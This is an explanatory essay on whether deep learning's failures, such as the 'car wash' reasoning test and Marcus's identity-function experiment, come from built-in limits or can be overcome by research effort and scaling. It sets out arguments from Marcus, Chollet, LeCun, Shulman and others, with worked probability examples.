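# Whether deep learning's limits are built in or can be overcome by research effort

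## The question and the terms it needs

Deep learning is the technique behind most of today's leading AI systems. Engineers repeatedly adjust the numerical weights of a neural network with many layers so that it makes fewer errors on data. Systems built this way write software, converse in many languages and solve competition mathematics at the level of human gold medallists. They also get simple things wrong, and researchers have argued for years over what those errors mean. Critics hold that the failures follow from how the method works, so more money and talent will not remove them. Their opponents answer that sustained effort has removed most such failures so far, and that the effort now going into AI is a reason to expect the rest to be solved too.

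### One failure and two readings of it

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), all four told him to walk, which would have left the car at home. The software vendor Opper then asked 53 models the same question ten times each. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 33 never gave the right answer, 15 gave it some of the time and only 5 gave it reliably. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave both answers to the same prompt.

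Some people took this as a failure of the method. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had already argued in June 2025, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, that language models' failures of reasoning are part of a deeper failure to form models of the world. On that reading, the network has learned that short distances go with walking, but it has no model of cars and places to check the advice against.

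Others saw the failures as work still to be done. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that the failing models were typically the smaller ones, or had their "thinking" mode switched off. His colleague Marina Danilevsky said the example no longer works, because it had circulated on Reddit and the models had since learned it. Learning that example doesn't show whether the models can answer the next question of the same kind.

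In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 questions that invite a calculation but hide an impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, caught the problem and declined the task in 54.8% of cases. Everyday performance is probably better, since the researchers kept the questions that a strong model had failed. They then took cases in which a model had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked about the same fact without the surrounding task. The model could often supply it. They conclude that the fault lies in "elicitation, not competence", and that better prompting closes much of the gap.

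The evidence on prompting is messier than that. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, a follow-up on the car wash question (2026), had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering correctly in 100 of 100 trials with a short prompt that structured the reasoning, and in 0 to 30% of trials once the same instructions sat inside a longer production prompt. And Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, doubted that right answers show much in the first place. They paired each question with a near-identical one in which the hidden requirement no longer applies. Someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card should walk, and a model that recommends driving there too has merely learned to favour the cautious option. Their measure is selectivity,

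S = p_A − p_R

where p_A is how often the model picks the cautious action when the requirement applies, and p_R how often it does so when the requirement is gone. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect p_A of 1.00 but a p_R of 0.18, so S was 0.82. Human raters reached 0.87, and one of the ten models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, edged past them at 0.88. Of twelve combinations of model and prompting fix, only one raised selectivity.

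At least one model already does about as well as people on such pairs, but most do not. Neither fact settles whether deep learning's limits are built in. Both views allow for wrong answers today, but they disagree about whether more research could overcome them.

### How the systems work

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Numbers that stand for the input, such as pixels or pieces of text, enter the first layer. Each unit there multiplies the numbers by its weights, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Training begins with more or less random weights. For every batch of examples the training software measures how far the output missed, as a single number, the loss L, and works out how L would change if each weight w rose a little. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

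w_new = w_old − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. After an enormous number of steps, the network can do the task, though no engineer has written a rule for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image network whose first layers learn to detect edges and whose deeper layers combine these into faces.

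A large language model is a deep network that developers first train to predict text. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that follows. The loss is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. This pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify.

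Developers make reasoning models by extending that last step. They pose problems with checkable answers, let the model write out long intermediate steps, and reward the attempts that end correctly. The resulting model uses more computing power on each question, which is what Hay means by "thinking" mode. Many products also wrap the model in a harness, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

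A model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so a user who corrects a chatbot does not permanently change it. As Danilevsky explained to IBM, the model learns only when its developer trains it again. Continual learning, in which a model would retain what it learns from new experience without losing earlier skills, is still a research aim.

Scaling means enlarging the model, its training data or its computing power while keeping the basic method the same. Developers have bet on it because performance improves with size in a regular pattern, which has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report calls these patterns, known as scaling laws, "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees". They also predict technical scores, which don't necessarily reflect how useful a model is. For example, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5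 even though it had improved about as much as the laws predicted.

### What "limit" and "surmountable" can mean

In the strongest sense, a limit is a proof that, under stated assumptions, no system of a given class can do a given task, regardless of resources. A weaker claim is that the present method cannot do the task, though another might. Weaker still is the claim that the present method would do it, but only with more data or computing power than anyone can supply today.

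People switch between these without noticing. In *Will scaling work?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) presented the dispute as a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic. The sceptic first argues that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 100,000 times more data than seems to exist. A few paragraphs later, he argues that a system that reasons so poorly after so much text may not be generalising at all, in which case no amount of extra data would help. The first objection is about the amount of data and the second is about the method, so different evidence would answer them.

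An observed failure does not by itself establish any of the three. Keyon Vafa led a study of whether models that predict well have also formed a model of the world. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, he said his team was asking "have they done it so far?", not whether models can or will.

"Surmountable" is just as loose. It can mean that the failure will be removed by scale alone, by changes within deep learning, or by adding other kinds of system, such as a calculator, a search program or a set of explicit rules. Changes within deep learning include a new architecture or a new way of rewarding the network, and reasoning models are one such change. The table compares the senses.

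| | More scale | Changes within deep learning | Adding other kinds of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Too costly today** | Removes it, once someone can pay | Remove it if they cut the cost enough | Removes it if the added part does the expensive work |
| **Out of reach of the present method** | No help, by definition | Help if "the method" means today's training recipe, and not if it means deep learning as such | May remove it |
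| **Impossible by proof** | No help, unless the proof assumes a fixed size | Help only if they break an assumption of the proof | Helps only if the combined system falls outside the proof |

A limit can be both built in and surmountable. If no amount of data, computing power or tuning would make a text-trained network check the unstated conditions of an errand, the limit is built in. It is still surmountable if adding a separate program that lists those conditions fixes the problem.

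Much of the public disagreement looks milder in this light. In Axios' 2019 article *A reality check for AI hubris*, Marcus wanted to borrow from symbolic reasoning, an older approach that spells out relationships between things. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos expected deep learning alone to drive another 20 years of advances. Both can be right, since those advances might still leave out what Marcus finds missing, and Domingos also thought the field too focused on deep learning. Patel's sceptic complained that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning raises a model's underlying abilities. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. Whether these models prove the sceptic wrong depends partly on whether "the method" meant only predicting the next token or anything broadly similar. Patel used the broader description when he gave his own odds.

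Some of the dispute remains after the sorting. For the same row of the table, one person may predict that changes within deep learning will be enough, while another predicts that only an added system will work.

### Difficulty and effort

We can know that a limit is surmountable without knowing when it will be overcome. Controlled fusion breaks no law of physics, and Patel lists fusion power among the things that are possible in theory but have stayed intractable. A second, independent question is therefore whether we can predict when a problem will be solved from the amount of effort spent on it, or whether the problem's difficulty far outweighs the effort.

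Owen Cotton-Barratt gives a clean way to separate the two in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He treats difficulty as a threshold D, the amount of resources at which the problem gives way. Effort is what people have spent so far. Before the fact nobody knows D, often not even to the nearest factor of ten. If D could lie anywhere between x and y, with every doubling in that range equally likely to contain it, then the chance of success by the time people have spent z is

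ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Each doubling of total effort therefore adds the same chance of success, and a wider range for D makes that chance smaller. If D lies between 1 and 1,000 units, a tenfold increase in effort covers a third of the range on a logarithmic scale. If D could be anything from 1 to 10 billion, the same increase covers a tenth. So an unprecedented rise in effort can be strong or weak evidence of coming success, depending on how uncertain the difficulty is, and the effort figures do not reduce that uncertainty.

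The formula assumes that a solution exists. Cotton-Barratt conceded this when a reader asked how long one should practise a levitation spell, and he suggested multiplying by the probability p that a solution is possible. The answer to the first question therefore affects the second. For effort spent enlarging today's networks, p is the chance that scale can remove the failure; for the whole field, which also tries other methods, p is higher. Counting all AI spending as effort on a given failure would be a mistake if most of it goes to a method that cannot remove that failure. Several researchers in the Axios article worried that this was happening, and that enthusiasm for deep learning was drawing people away from whatever the next advance would need.

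Someone can think deep learning is a dead end and still expect thousands of well-funded researchers to find its replacement quickly. The computer scientist Ernest Davis was pessimistic about both the method and the pace of research in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*. In 2019 he held that the field needed a major turnaround before it could solve common sense, and that the solution would take decades even after that. On how long progress could take, Long and Bergal's *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks's point that several fields have taken centuries to solve, and that AI could be another.

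Forecasts of advanced AI depend heavily on which answer is right. In December 2023 Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together produce artificial general intelligence by 2040, roughly meaning AI that can automate most cognitive work. He gave the other 30% to his sceptic being right about language models and everything like them, so his forecast depends almost entirely on which kind of limit the field faces. Asya Bergal's 2020 talk *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon* distinguished two possibilities. Current methods might be fundamentally insufficient, or they might be sufficient in principle but too difficult to carry through in practice. In the second case, investors could lose patience once the easy tasks are done, and the research effort would shrink.

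The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD. In one, progress stalls because existing approaches hit fundamental limits, or because computing power, money or new ideas run short. In another, progress continues because extensions of those approaches or new algorithms overcome current shortcomings, such as the lack of continual learning. The report treats all four scenarios as plausible and finds little agreement among experts on which is most likely.

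Several narrower disputes follow from the two questions. Researchers disagree about how far impossibility theorems for neural networks apply to the systems people build and use. They also draw opposite lessons from the record of research productivity, the progress that a given amount of effort produces. Another dispute is whether P versus NP, the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check, is a fair model for the problems AI faces. The same doubt applies to comparisons with cancer research, which, unlike work on P versus NP, has made partial progress. People also dispute whether each successful technique in AI's history brought the goal nearer or mainly uncovered secondary obstacles, difficulties that nobody could see until the technique had removed an earlier one. Critics have named specific limits of deep learning before, and those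 predictions can be checked.

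## The case that the limits are built into deep learning

To show that a limit is built in, the critics need to identify something in the way a network learns that makes the failure unavoidable. Gary Marcus proposed such a mechanism in 1998, when the networks psychologists studied typically had three layers, and he has relied on it in much of his writing about AI since.

### The network that could not copy a 1

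In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) tried to teach a network the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns its input. The network received each number as ten binary digits, one per input unit, and had to reproduce them on ten output units. It succeeded when trained on all 1,024 possible patterns. Marcus then trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, so it never saw a 1 in the last place. When he tested it on odd numbers, it kept answering with a final 0. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) gives a four-digit version. A network trained on pairs such as 0010 → 0010 and 1010 → 1010 copies 1110 correctly, but it also answers 1110 when given 1111. People who see the same examples typically answer 1111.

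The reason lies in backpropagation, the procedure that works out how much each weight should change. For the weight that connects a unit with activity a to a given output unit, the change is

Δw = η × (t − o) × o × (1 − o) × a

where t is the value the output unit should have given, o the value it did give, and η the step size. Take the last output unit. Its target t is 0 in every training example. If it starts out giving 0.5, then with η and a both equal to 1 the change is (0 − 0.5) × 0.5 × 0.5, or −0.125. Further examples keep lowering the weight, until the unit gives nearly 0 for any input. The other nine output units are learning to copy all this time, but their targets and outputs appear nowhere in the last unit's equation, so it gains nothing from their progress. A similar thing happens at the input end. The last input digit is 0 for every even number, so a is 0, Δw is 0, and the weights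 leading out of that unit keep their random starting values.

Marcus calls this training independence, and it explains why the remedies he tried made no difference. Hidden layers give each output unit more elaborate features to combine, but each unit still learns independently of the others. More examples of the same kind don't help either. He trained a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, on sentences like "a rose is a rose", but when he gave it "a blicket is a", it did not answer "blicket". By his reasoning, a network that has learned the pattern for 999 words would still fail on the thousandth. Experience with the same digits in a different task didn't help either. He taught the copying network all ten digits and then taught it to reverse strings using only even numbers, but it did not learn to reverse the odd ones.

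The even numbers fit the rules "copy the number" and "copy even numbers and subtract 1 from odd ones" equally well, and Marcus accepts that the network's choice is a reasonable induction. But he objects that people choose differently. In a 1999 study, he and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants syllable patterns such as "la ta ta", and the infants recognised the same pattern in syllables they had not heard during training.

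Marcus concludes that the mind, unlike these networks, has variables, which are placeholders that can stand for any item, and operations that work on whatever the placeholder holds. A computer's copy instruction, for example, handles a new string correctly the first time because it doesn't depend on which strings came before. Marcus leaves open the possibility that other neural networks could perform such operations. Engineers could wire a network to bind values to variables, and his proof covers only networks without that machinery. Some setting of the weights lets even those networks compute the identity function, but training on the even numbers doesn't produce that setting.

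### How far the example carries

Other researchers have found the same thing with ordinary numbers. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) describes networks that were trained to reproduce numbers between −5 and 5 and then tested on numbers between −20 and 20. The error rose steeply on both sides of the trained range, although many of the designs could in theory represent the function exactly. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) gives a formal proof of this kind of failure for a class of learning algorithms.

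The result is narrower than it first looks, though. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) took Marcus's task, which uses even numbers for training and odd numbers for testing, and presented four ways to learn it. One was a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position, so whatever it learns about copying the first digit also applies to the last. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) found that encoding also matters. Networks that gave each symbol its own unit failed completely on new symbols, while networks that spread each symbol over several shared units partly succeeded.

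*Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) raises a more basic objection. The input and output units are separate sets, and nothing in the network indicates that the last unit in one corresponds to the last unit in the other. People see the correspondence at once because the digits line up on the page. If so, Marcus's subjects had information that his network lacked.

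So for this task the limit is built into one architecture with one encoding, and a different deep learning architecture removes it. But someone had to know in advance which positions to treat alike. Marcus grants that convolution guarantees success for one family of such problems, those in which objects shift within an image, but he denies that it is a general solution.

Whether the 1998 argument applies to large language models depends on how the training space is defined. Marcus originally gave an exact definition, under which an input lies outside the space if it contains a feature value that never occurred in training, such as a 1 in the last place. A language model splits an unfamiliar word like "blicket" into pieces that occurred many times in its training, so the word need not lie outside the space by that original definition. Marcus later wrote of the training *distribution* instead,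 a looser idea, since no equation marks where a distribution ends. The derivation therefore does not settle what a modern model will do with an unusual problem, and researchers have to test it.

*How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) rejects this move from proof to testing. It argues that a trained network keeps a record of outcomes, whereas algebra supplies an operation, and that scale only lengthens the record. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a larger model forms the past tense of more invented verbs correctly. But if a model handled every invented verb that anyone tried, the operation missing inside it would make no difference to its users. The paper is also promoting its own architecture, which has symbolic operations as its basic parts.

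### From copied digits to the Tower of Hanoi

Twenty years after the experiment, *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018) listed ten concerns about the technique. It needs too much data, transfers poorly to new situations, has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure such as nested clauses, struggles with inferences that go beyond the text, and can't inherently tell causes from correlations. It is also opaque, hard to combine with prior knowledge, dependent on a stable world, easy to fool and difficult to engineer with. Marcus traced many of these concerns back to the copying problem. For instance, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added one distracting sentence to passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen models dropped from 75% to 36%. Marcus's explanation is that the models had learned patterns that held only for inputs close to their training examples.

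Nine of the paper's ten headings on limits contain the words "thus far". The paper also says that nothing is wrong with the underlying mathematics and that the field should keep deep learning as one tool among many. These statements fall short of claiming a permanent barrier. The paper's stronger claim is that deep learning had no general solution to the problem of generalising outside the training space.

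Marcus has since applied the argument to newer systems. *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* discusses a driverless car that crashed into an overturned double trailer. A computer scientist who analysed the crash said that such systems are not familiar with trailers in that position, whereas a person would have seen that something big was in the road. Marcus attributes such failures to the "localism" of training, his earlier point about weights that learn separately. In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Hoffmann, he summarised the point by saying that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function".

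In 2025, Marcus's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* made the same case against reasoning models. Researchers at Apple had given them the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Claude solved it less than 80% of the time with seven discs and almost never with eight. Giving the models the solution procedure did not help. Marcus concluded that they had learned only to imitate the algorithm over short stretches.

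He acknowledged that many people also fail with eight discs, but replied that a machine meant to surpass people should not share their limits. That is a fair standard for a product. But the machine's failure is weaker evidence of a missing mechanism, because people are supposed to have that mechanism and they fail too. Readers commented under the article that Gemini 2.5 Flash had given them a correct solution and code for eight discs, and that another system had managed nine. These are anecdotes about single attempts, but they do show that a model can avoid the difficulty of writing out every move by writing a program for the puzzle.

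### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

François Chollet, who wrote the deep-learning library Keras, argues from geometry in *The limitations of deep learning* (2017). He describes a network as turning its input into a point in a space of many dimensions. Each layer then stretches or folds that space a little, until the point lands where the answer should be. Because this transformation has to be smooth for training to work, the network needs examples spread densely over the region where it will operate. It can fill in answers between those examples, but its output quickly stops making sense away from them.

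Chollet calls this local generalisation. People are capable of what he calls extreme generalisation, which means handling something quite new with little or no experience of it. In his example of a Moon landing, a network that learned launch settings by trial would need thousands or millions of launches, while engineers work out the settings from physics and need only one or a few.

He concluded from this that no amount of training data would teach such models to program or to plan far ahead. His example was turning a written product description into working code. Language models now write software from descriptions every day. Either the smooth transformations can express far more than he thought, or models that use intermediate steps and tools no longer fit his description of a single pass from input to output.

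This success doesn't affect the argument of his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which separates skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Developers can reach almost any level of skill by building knowledge of the task into the system or by feeding it enough examples. A high score therefore reveals little about intelligence unless one knows how much built-in knowledge and how many examples it required. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency of acquiring skills over a range of tasks, given what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how much the new tasks differed from the old. If one learner masters a game in 100 rounds and another needs 10 million to reach the same skill, the first is far more intelligent by his measure. He designed the ARC puzzles to test for this efficiency.

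In Marcus's more everyday example, someone who is told that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 can immediately say whether they have one.

Unlike the limit in the copying experiment, poor efficiency does not rule out any particular skill, provided that somebody can supply the data. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, observed that developers were demonstrating reasoning models on mathematics and coding, where a computer can generate and verify training material in huge quantities. In those fields, inefficiency mainly adds expense. It matters much more where examples are scarce or nobody can check the answers, and no amount of spending will produce a large training set for a situation that has never occurred.

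### Errors that multiply

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning and for years the head of AI research at Meta, aims at a narrower target: models that produce their answers one token at a time. Suppose each step has a probability e of going wrong, independently of the others, and a wrong step is never repaired. A run of n steps is then flawless with probability

P = (1 − e)^n

If the error rate per step, e, is 1%, a run of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a run of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. Better training makes longer runs feasible, but the success rate still falls as runs get longer. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the success rate of a 1,000-step run to 37%, but a 10,000-step run is then about as unlikely to succeed as the 1,000-step run was at 1%.

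The arithmetic is right, but both assumptions are doubtful. Errors need not be independent. A model might misunderstand one task in ten and get 10% of its steps wrong there, but make no mistakes on the other nine. Its average error rate would still be 1% per step, yet 90% of its 1,000-step runs would be flawless. The Tower of Hanoi results don't fit a constant error rate either, but there Claude did worse on the longer puzzle than a constant rate predicts. Seven discs take at least 127 moves and eight take 255. If Claude solved seven discs 75% of the time, its error rate would be about 0.23% per move, and the same rate would let it solve eight discs 56% of the time. It almost never solved eight, so something about the longer puzzle must have spoiled whole runs.

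Errors can also be corrected. If a checking step catches and repairs 99 of every 100 errors, a 1% error rate per step falls to 0.01%, and the 1,000-step run succeeds about 90% of the time. Reasoning models go back over their work, and a harness can run a program's tests after each change. Checking only helps when the system can recognise an error. On a long task with no test to run, such as planning a company's reorganisation, errors may still build up much as LeCun's formula describes.

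### What critics said the field was leaving out

In an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Ernest Davis, Marcus's co-author, said that nobody knew how to give computers a basic commonsense understanding of the world, represent the meaning of language or of what a camera sees, or explain learning with a good theory. He did not think deep learning, where the preference is to train one network from raw input to final answer, was particularly aimed at any of these problems, so he called for a turnaround. He said he would be surprised if AI reached human levels across the board within 50 years.

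This is an expert's judgement of a research programme, and it doesn't show that the programme must fail. A field can solve a problem it isn't aiming at. Davis said he would shorten his forecast if there were startling progress on understanding, such as a program that could read a story or watch a film and answer questions about it.

By 2022 the argument was about GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated it on Aaronson's blog, in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). Pinker separated the scientific question of whether people use language the way GPT-3 does from the engineering question of whether making such models larger is the way to better AI.

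He gave several pieces of evidence on the scientific question. GPT-3 trained on half a trillion words, which he put at about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years. Even if a child heard speech continuously for those three years, GPT-3 would have had more than 3,000 times as much language to learn from. Children also need social interaction. Hearing children of deaf parents don't pick up spoken language from radio and television, whereas GPT-3 learned from text alone. A toddler's early sentences look nothing like the output of a half-trained model. And people use language mainly to express their intentions and work out those of others, which GPT-3 wasn't designed to do.

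This makes GPT-3 a poor theory of how children learn, but it is much weaker evidence about what a larger model could do. Pinker recognised this, noting that an aeroplane can outdo a bird without working like one. He still doubted that bigger models would stop making silly mistakes, because he thought huge training sets could at best compensate for lacking a model of the world. He also thought "general intelligence" was a meaningless goal, since there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. But he admitted that his intuitions about what these networks could do had already turned out to be wrong.

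Aaronson replied that he didn't need a definition of superintelligence, because a program that simulated Einstein's brain, neuron by neuron, at a thousand times the speed would plainly count. For him, whether anyone could build one was "merely" an engineering question. Pinker answered that a thousandfold speed-up is trivial compared with the number of possible scientific theories, which grows exponentially with their complexity, and that experiments would still take time. Aaronson objected that the simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's gift for finding short cuts through the possible theories. He seems right, but his thought experiment shows only that some machine could be that intelligent, and gives no reason to expect that a scaled-up text predictor would be. Pinker made a similar point when he said that current AI was not heading towards an artificial Einstein.

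### What the critics would build instead

Marcus wants hybrid systems that combine a neural network, which is good at learning from large amounts of data, with a symbolic part that holds variables, facts and rules. He and Pinker proposed such a division for the English past tense in the early 1990s, with a network-like memory storing irregular forms such as "sang" and a rule adding "-ed" to all other verbs, including new ones. Marcus counts AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a working hybrid because it combines neural networks with a search through a tree of possible moves. He concedes that the symbolic part is only a partial answer, because operations over variables don't explain how a system learns its rules.

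In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), Marcus gave a 90% chance that AI needs a shift in approach and an 80% chance that symbol manipulation must be part of it. His opponent, the blogger Scott Alexander, had put those chances at 60% and 34%. Marcus also insisted that the failures of large models were evidence for his position, not proof of it.

Marcus thinks the labs now agree with him. In a post of 27 May, he called their use of harnesses and symbolic tools an "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years (Marcus, 2026). He has a point, because a language model that runs a program to do its arithmetic is relying on operations over variables. But the network still determines which program to write, and it learned to do that from data. The combination supports his claim that pure networks were not enough. It also weakens the pessimism that people took from that claim,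 because the field added the missing part without abandoning deep learning.

Chollet's alternative is program synthesis, in which a system searches for a short program that explains the examples it has seen. A program for copying digits would treat the last place like all the others, so a system that found one would pass Marcus's test after seeing a handful of cases. This is difficult because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Chollet proposes using deep learning to guide the search towards promising programs, and in 2025 he co-founded a laboratory, Ndea, to work on this.

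LeCun would replace next-token prediction with a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change after a given action, so that the system can compare plans before it acts. The predictions are abstract rather than pixel by pixel or word by word. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company devoted to the idea. He and Marcus agreed in 2022 that scale alone would probably not be enough, but they disagree about what is missing. LeCun's world models would still be deep networks trained by gradient descent, so if Marcus is right that a learner needs explicit variables, they would have the same fault as current language models.

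## The case that enough effort will overcome the limits

Marcus, Chollet and LeCun each think today's systems lack something specific, but they disagree about what it is. One argument on the other side doesn't depend on identifying what is missing. Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made it on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. When the host asked why AI should ever become reliable enough to speed up AI research, Shulman replied, "The broad reason is the inputs are scaling up."

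### The argument from inputs

Nobody knows how much computing power it would take to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), but Shulman thinks we can set rough bounds. At the low end, he doubts that early AI researchers could have created AGI with the computation used in one minute of a fruit fly's life. Calculators beat brains at arithmetic with very little computation, but arithmetic happens to suit fast, reliable machines that work one step at a time.

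He puts a brute-force rerun of evolution at the high end. Evolution produced intelligence, so a search on the same scale should be enough, and engineers could avoid much of the effort. They could select for intelligence the whole time, whereas evolution also selected for resisting malaria and surviving famines. They wouldn't need to try the same fatal mutation a billion times. Gradient descent also calculates how every weight should change, and a network keeps what it has learned, while each generation of animals starts again from what fits into its DNA.

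Between these ends, Shulman gives roughly equal probability to each factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt makes the same assumption about difficulty in general. Shulman said that in the 2000s he would have put some weight on 10^25 operations, some on 10^30 and some on 10^35. He would also have lowered the odds of AGI in the next five or ten years, because nothing at the time looked close to it.

The chance of success in a given year then depends on how much of the range researchers cover that year. Citing data from the research organisation Epoch AI, Shulman said that the computing power used for machine learning systems had grown by more than 20 orders of magnitude since 1952, perhaps 24. A little over half of that growth came in the 58 years to 2010 and the rest in the next 13, so the pace rose from about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year to more than 0.8. He expected the current expansion to cover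 about half of the remaining range in roughly ten years. Someone who initially spreads probability evenly across the range, and who thinks people will build AGI eventually, should therefore give it about a 50% chance of arriving in that period.

### A worked example

Suppose the largest systems today use 1 unit of computing power, and AGI needs some amount between 1 and 10^12 units, with every order of magnitude equally likely. If computing power grows by a factor g each year, the share of the range covered in a year is

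s = log₁₀(g) / 12

Fivefold annual growth in computing power covers 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or 5.8% of the range of amounts that might be required. If budgets stayed flat and the same money bought twice as much computing power every two years, researchers would cover only 1.3% a year. They would know equally little about the required amount in both cases, but their chance of reaching it in the first year would be more than four times higher with fivefold growth.

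Each unsuccessful year also rules out part of the range, which makes the rest more likely. After t years without success, the chance for the following year is

h = s / (1 − s × t)

At fivefold growth, researchers cover the whole range in about 17 years. The last column of the table shows the result if the money runs out after five years and growth slows to doubling every two years.

| Year | Fivefold growth throughout | Fivefold growth for five years only |
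|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| 6 | 8.2% | 1.8% |
| 11 | 14% | 1.9% |
| 16 | 46% | 2.2% |

The drop in year 6 explains why someone might forecast that AGI is likely by about 2030 but much less likely in each year after that. The AI researcher Abram Demski defended such a forecast in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. He argued that spending on computing clusters could not keep growing exponentially beyond 2030 without something extreme happening, so the yearly chance "plummets" if nobody has succeeded by then. Ege Erdil of Epoch raises a similar worry in the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, where he points out that past breakthroughs relied on computing power growing by nine orders of magnitude in a decade, a pace that may be unsustainable.

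Better algorithms would make the drop smaller. Shulman spoke of software progress that doubles effective computing power every eight months, which adds another 0.45 orders of magnitude a year. If that continued when the money ran out, the chance in year 6 would be 9.6% instead of 18.4%, a drop of about half rather than almost four fifths. But researchers find many of those improvements through experiments, which also need computing power, so software progress might slow too.

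The steep rise in the middle column also assumes that the answer certainly lies somewhere in the range. Suppose instead there is only a 50% chance that some amount of computing power in the range would be enough for today's methods. The yearly chance of success then starts at 2.9% and rises to only 5.2% by year 16. By then, 15 years of failure have cut the probability that the range contains an answer from 50% to 11%. Someone who thinks deep learning has a built-in limit can therefore accept all of Shulman's arithmetic and still become more pessimistic with every failed expansion.

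The same record of computing power can also support later dates. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu ask how many core abilities AI needs for a very broad economic impact, and how many of them emerged over the last nine or ten orders of magnitude of growth in computing power. If half of them emerged over ten orders of magnitude and the other half need ten more, the rest would take about 14 years with computing power growing fivefold a year, or about 66 years with it doubling every two years.

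### Reasons to expect a solution at all

The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible. It runs on just 20 watts, which costs a fraction of a cent an hour, according to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. In the 2000s, Shulman also thought neuroscientists could work out the brain's methods if AI researchers failed to find their own. He now thinks AI has hardly needed this help. Patel compared this to aviation, where birds showed that flight was possible but jet engines don't work by flapping.

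The brain shows that intelligence can run on about 20 watts once the design exists. Evolution is evidence about the resources needed to find a design, and its search took far more power than that. Neither shows that deep learning can produce intelligence. They raise Cotton-Barratt's p, the probability that a solution exists, for the field as a whole but not for a particular method.

Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" is often cited as a reason to think that computing power matters more than method. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and found that researchers kept trying to build their own knowledge of a field into their programs. In chess and Go, for example, they encoded what strong players know. This helped at first, but search and learning, which could make use of more computing power, eventually did much better. If that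 pattern continues, cheaper computing power will overcome many of today's limits, and the hand-built structure that critics want to add may turn out to be unnecessary.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about existential risk from AI, thinks people read too much into this lesson. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he accepts that general methods have beaten hand-coded knowledge, but points out that somebody still has to invent those methods. He is right, because a larger computer does not supply the methods to run on it.

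Another argument is that thousands of capable people at rival companies are trying to build AGI, with enormous rewards for success, so if there is a way to do it, one of them should find it. Benson-Tilsen grants that markets are good at finding whatever is feasible. But if more understanding is needed, those people still have to produce it, and he calls it an "accounting mistake" to treat their future discoveries as something the field already has. Having many teams also helps less if they share an approach. If 20 teams each have an independent 5% chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. If all 20 follow the same plan, and it would work for all of them or none, the chance is still 5%.

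### When one input grows more slowly

Benson-Tilsen mainly objects that Shulman's inputs argument is valid only if every input AGI needs is growing. He thinks AGI will probably take several more ideas on the level of gradient descent or universal computation. Such ideas come from what he calls "great natural philosophers" thinking about intelligence, and the supply of that kind of thinking has grown only a little. Many of the new researchers think alike, and many are enlarging, applying or varying existing ideas. Extra people also do little to speed up discoveries when each depends on the one before.

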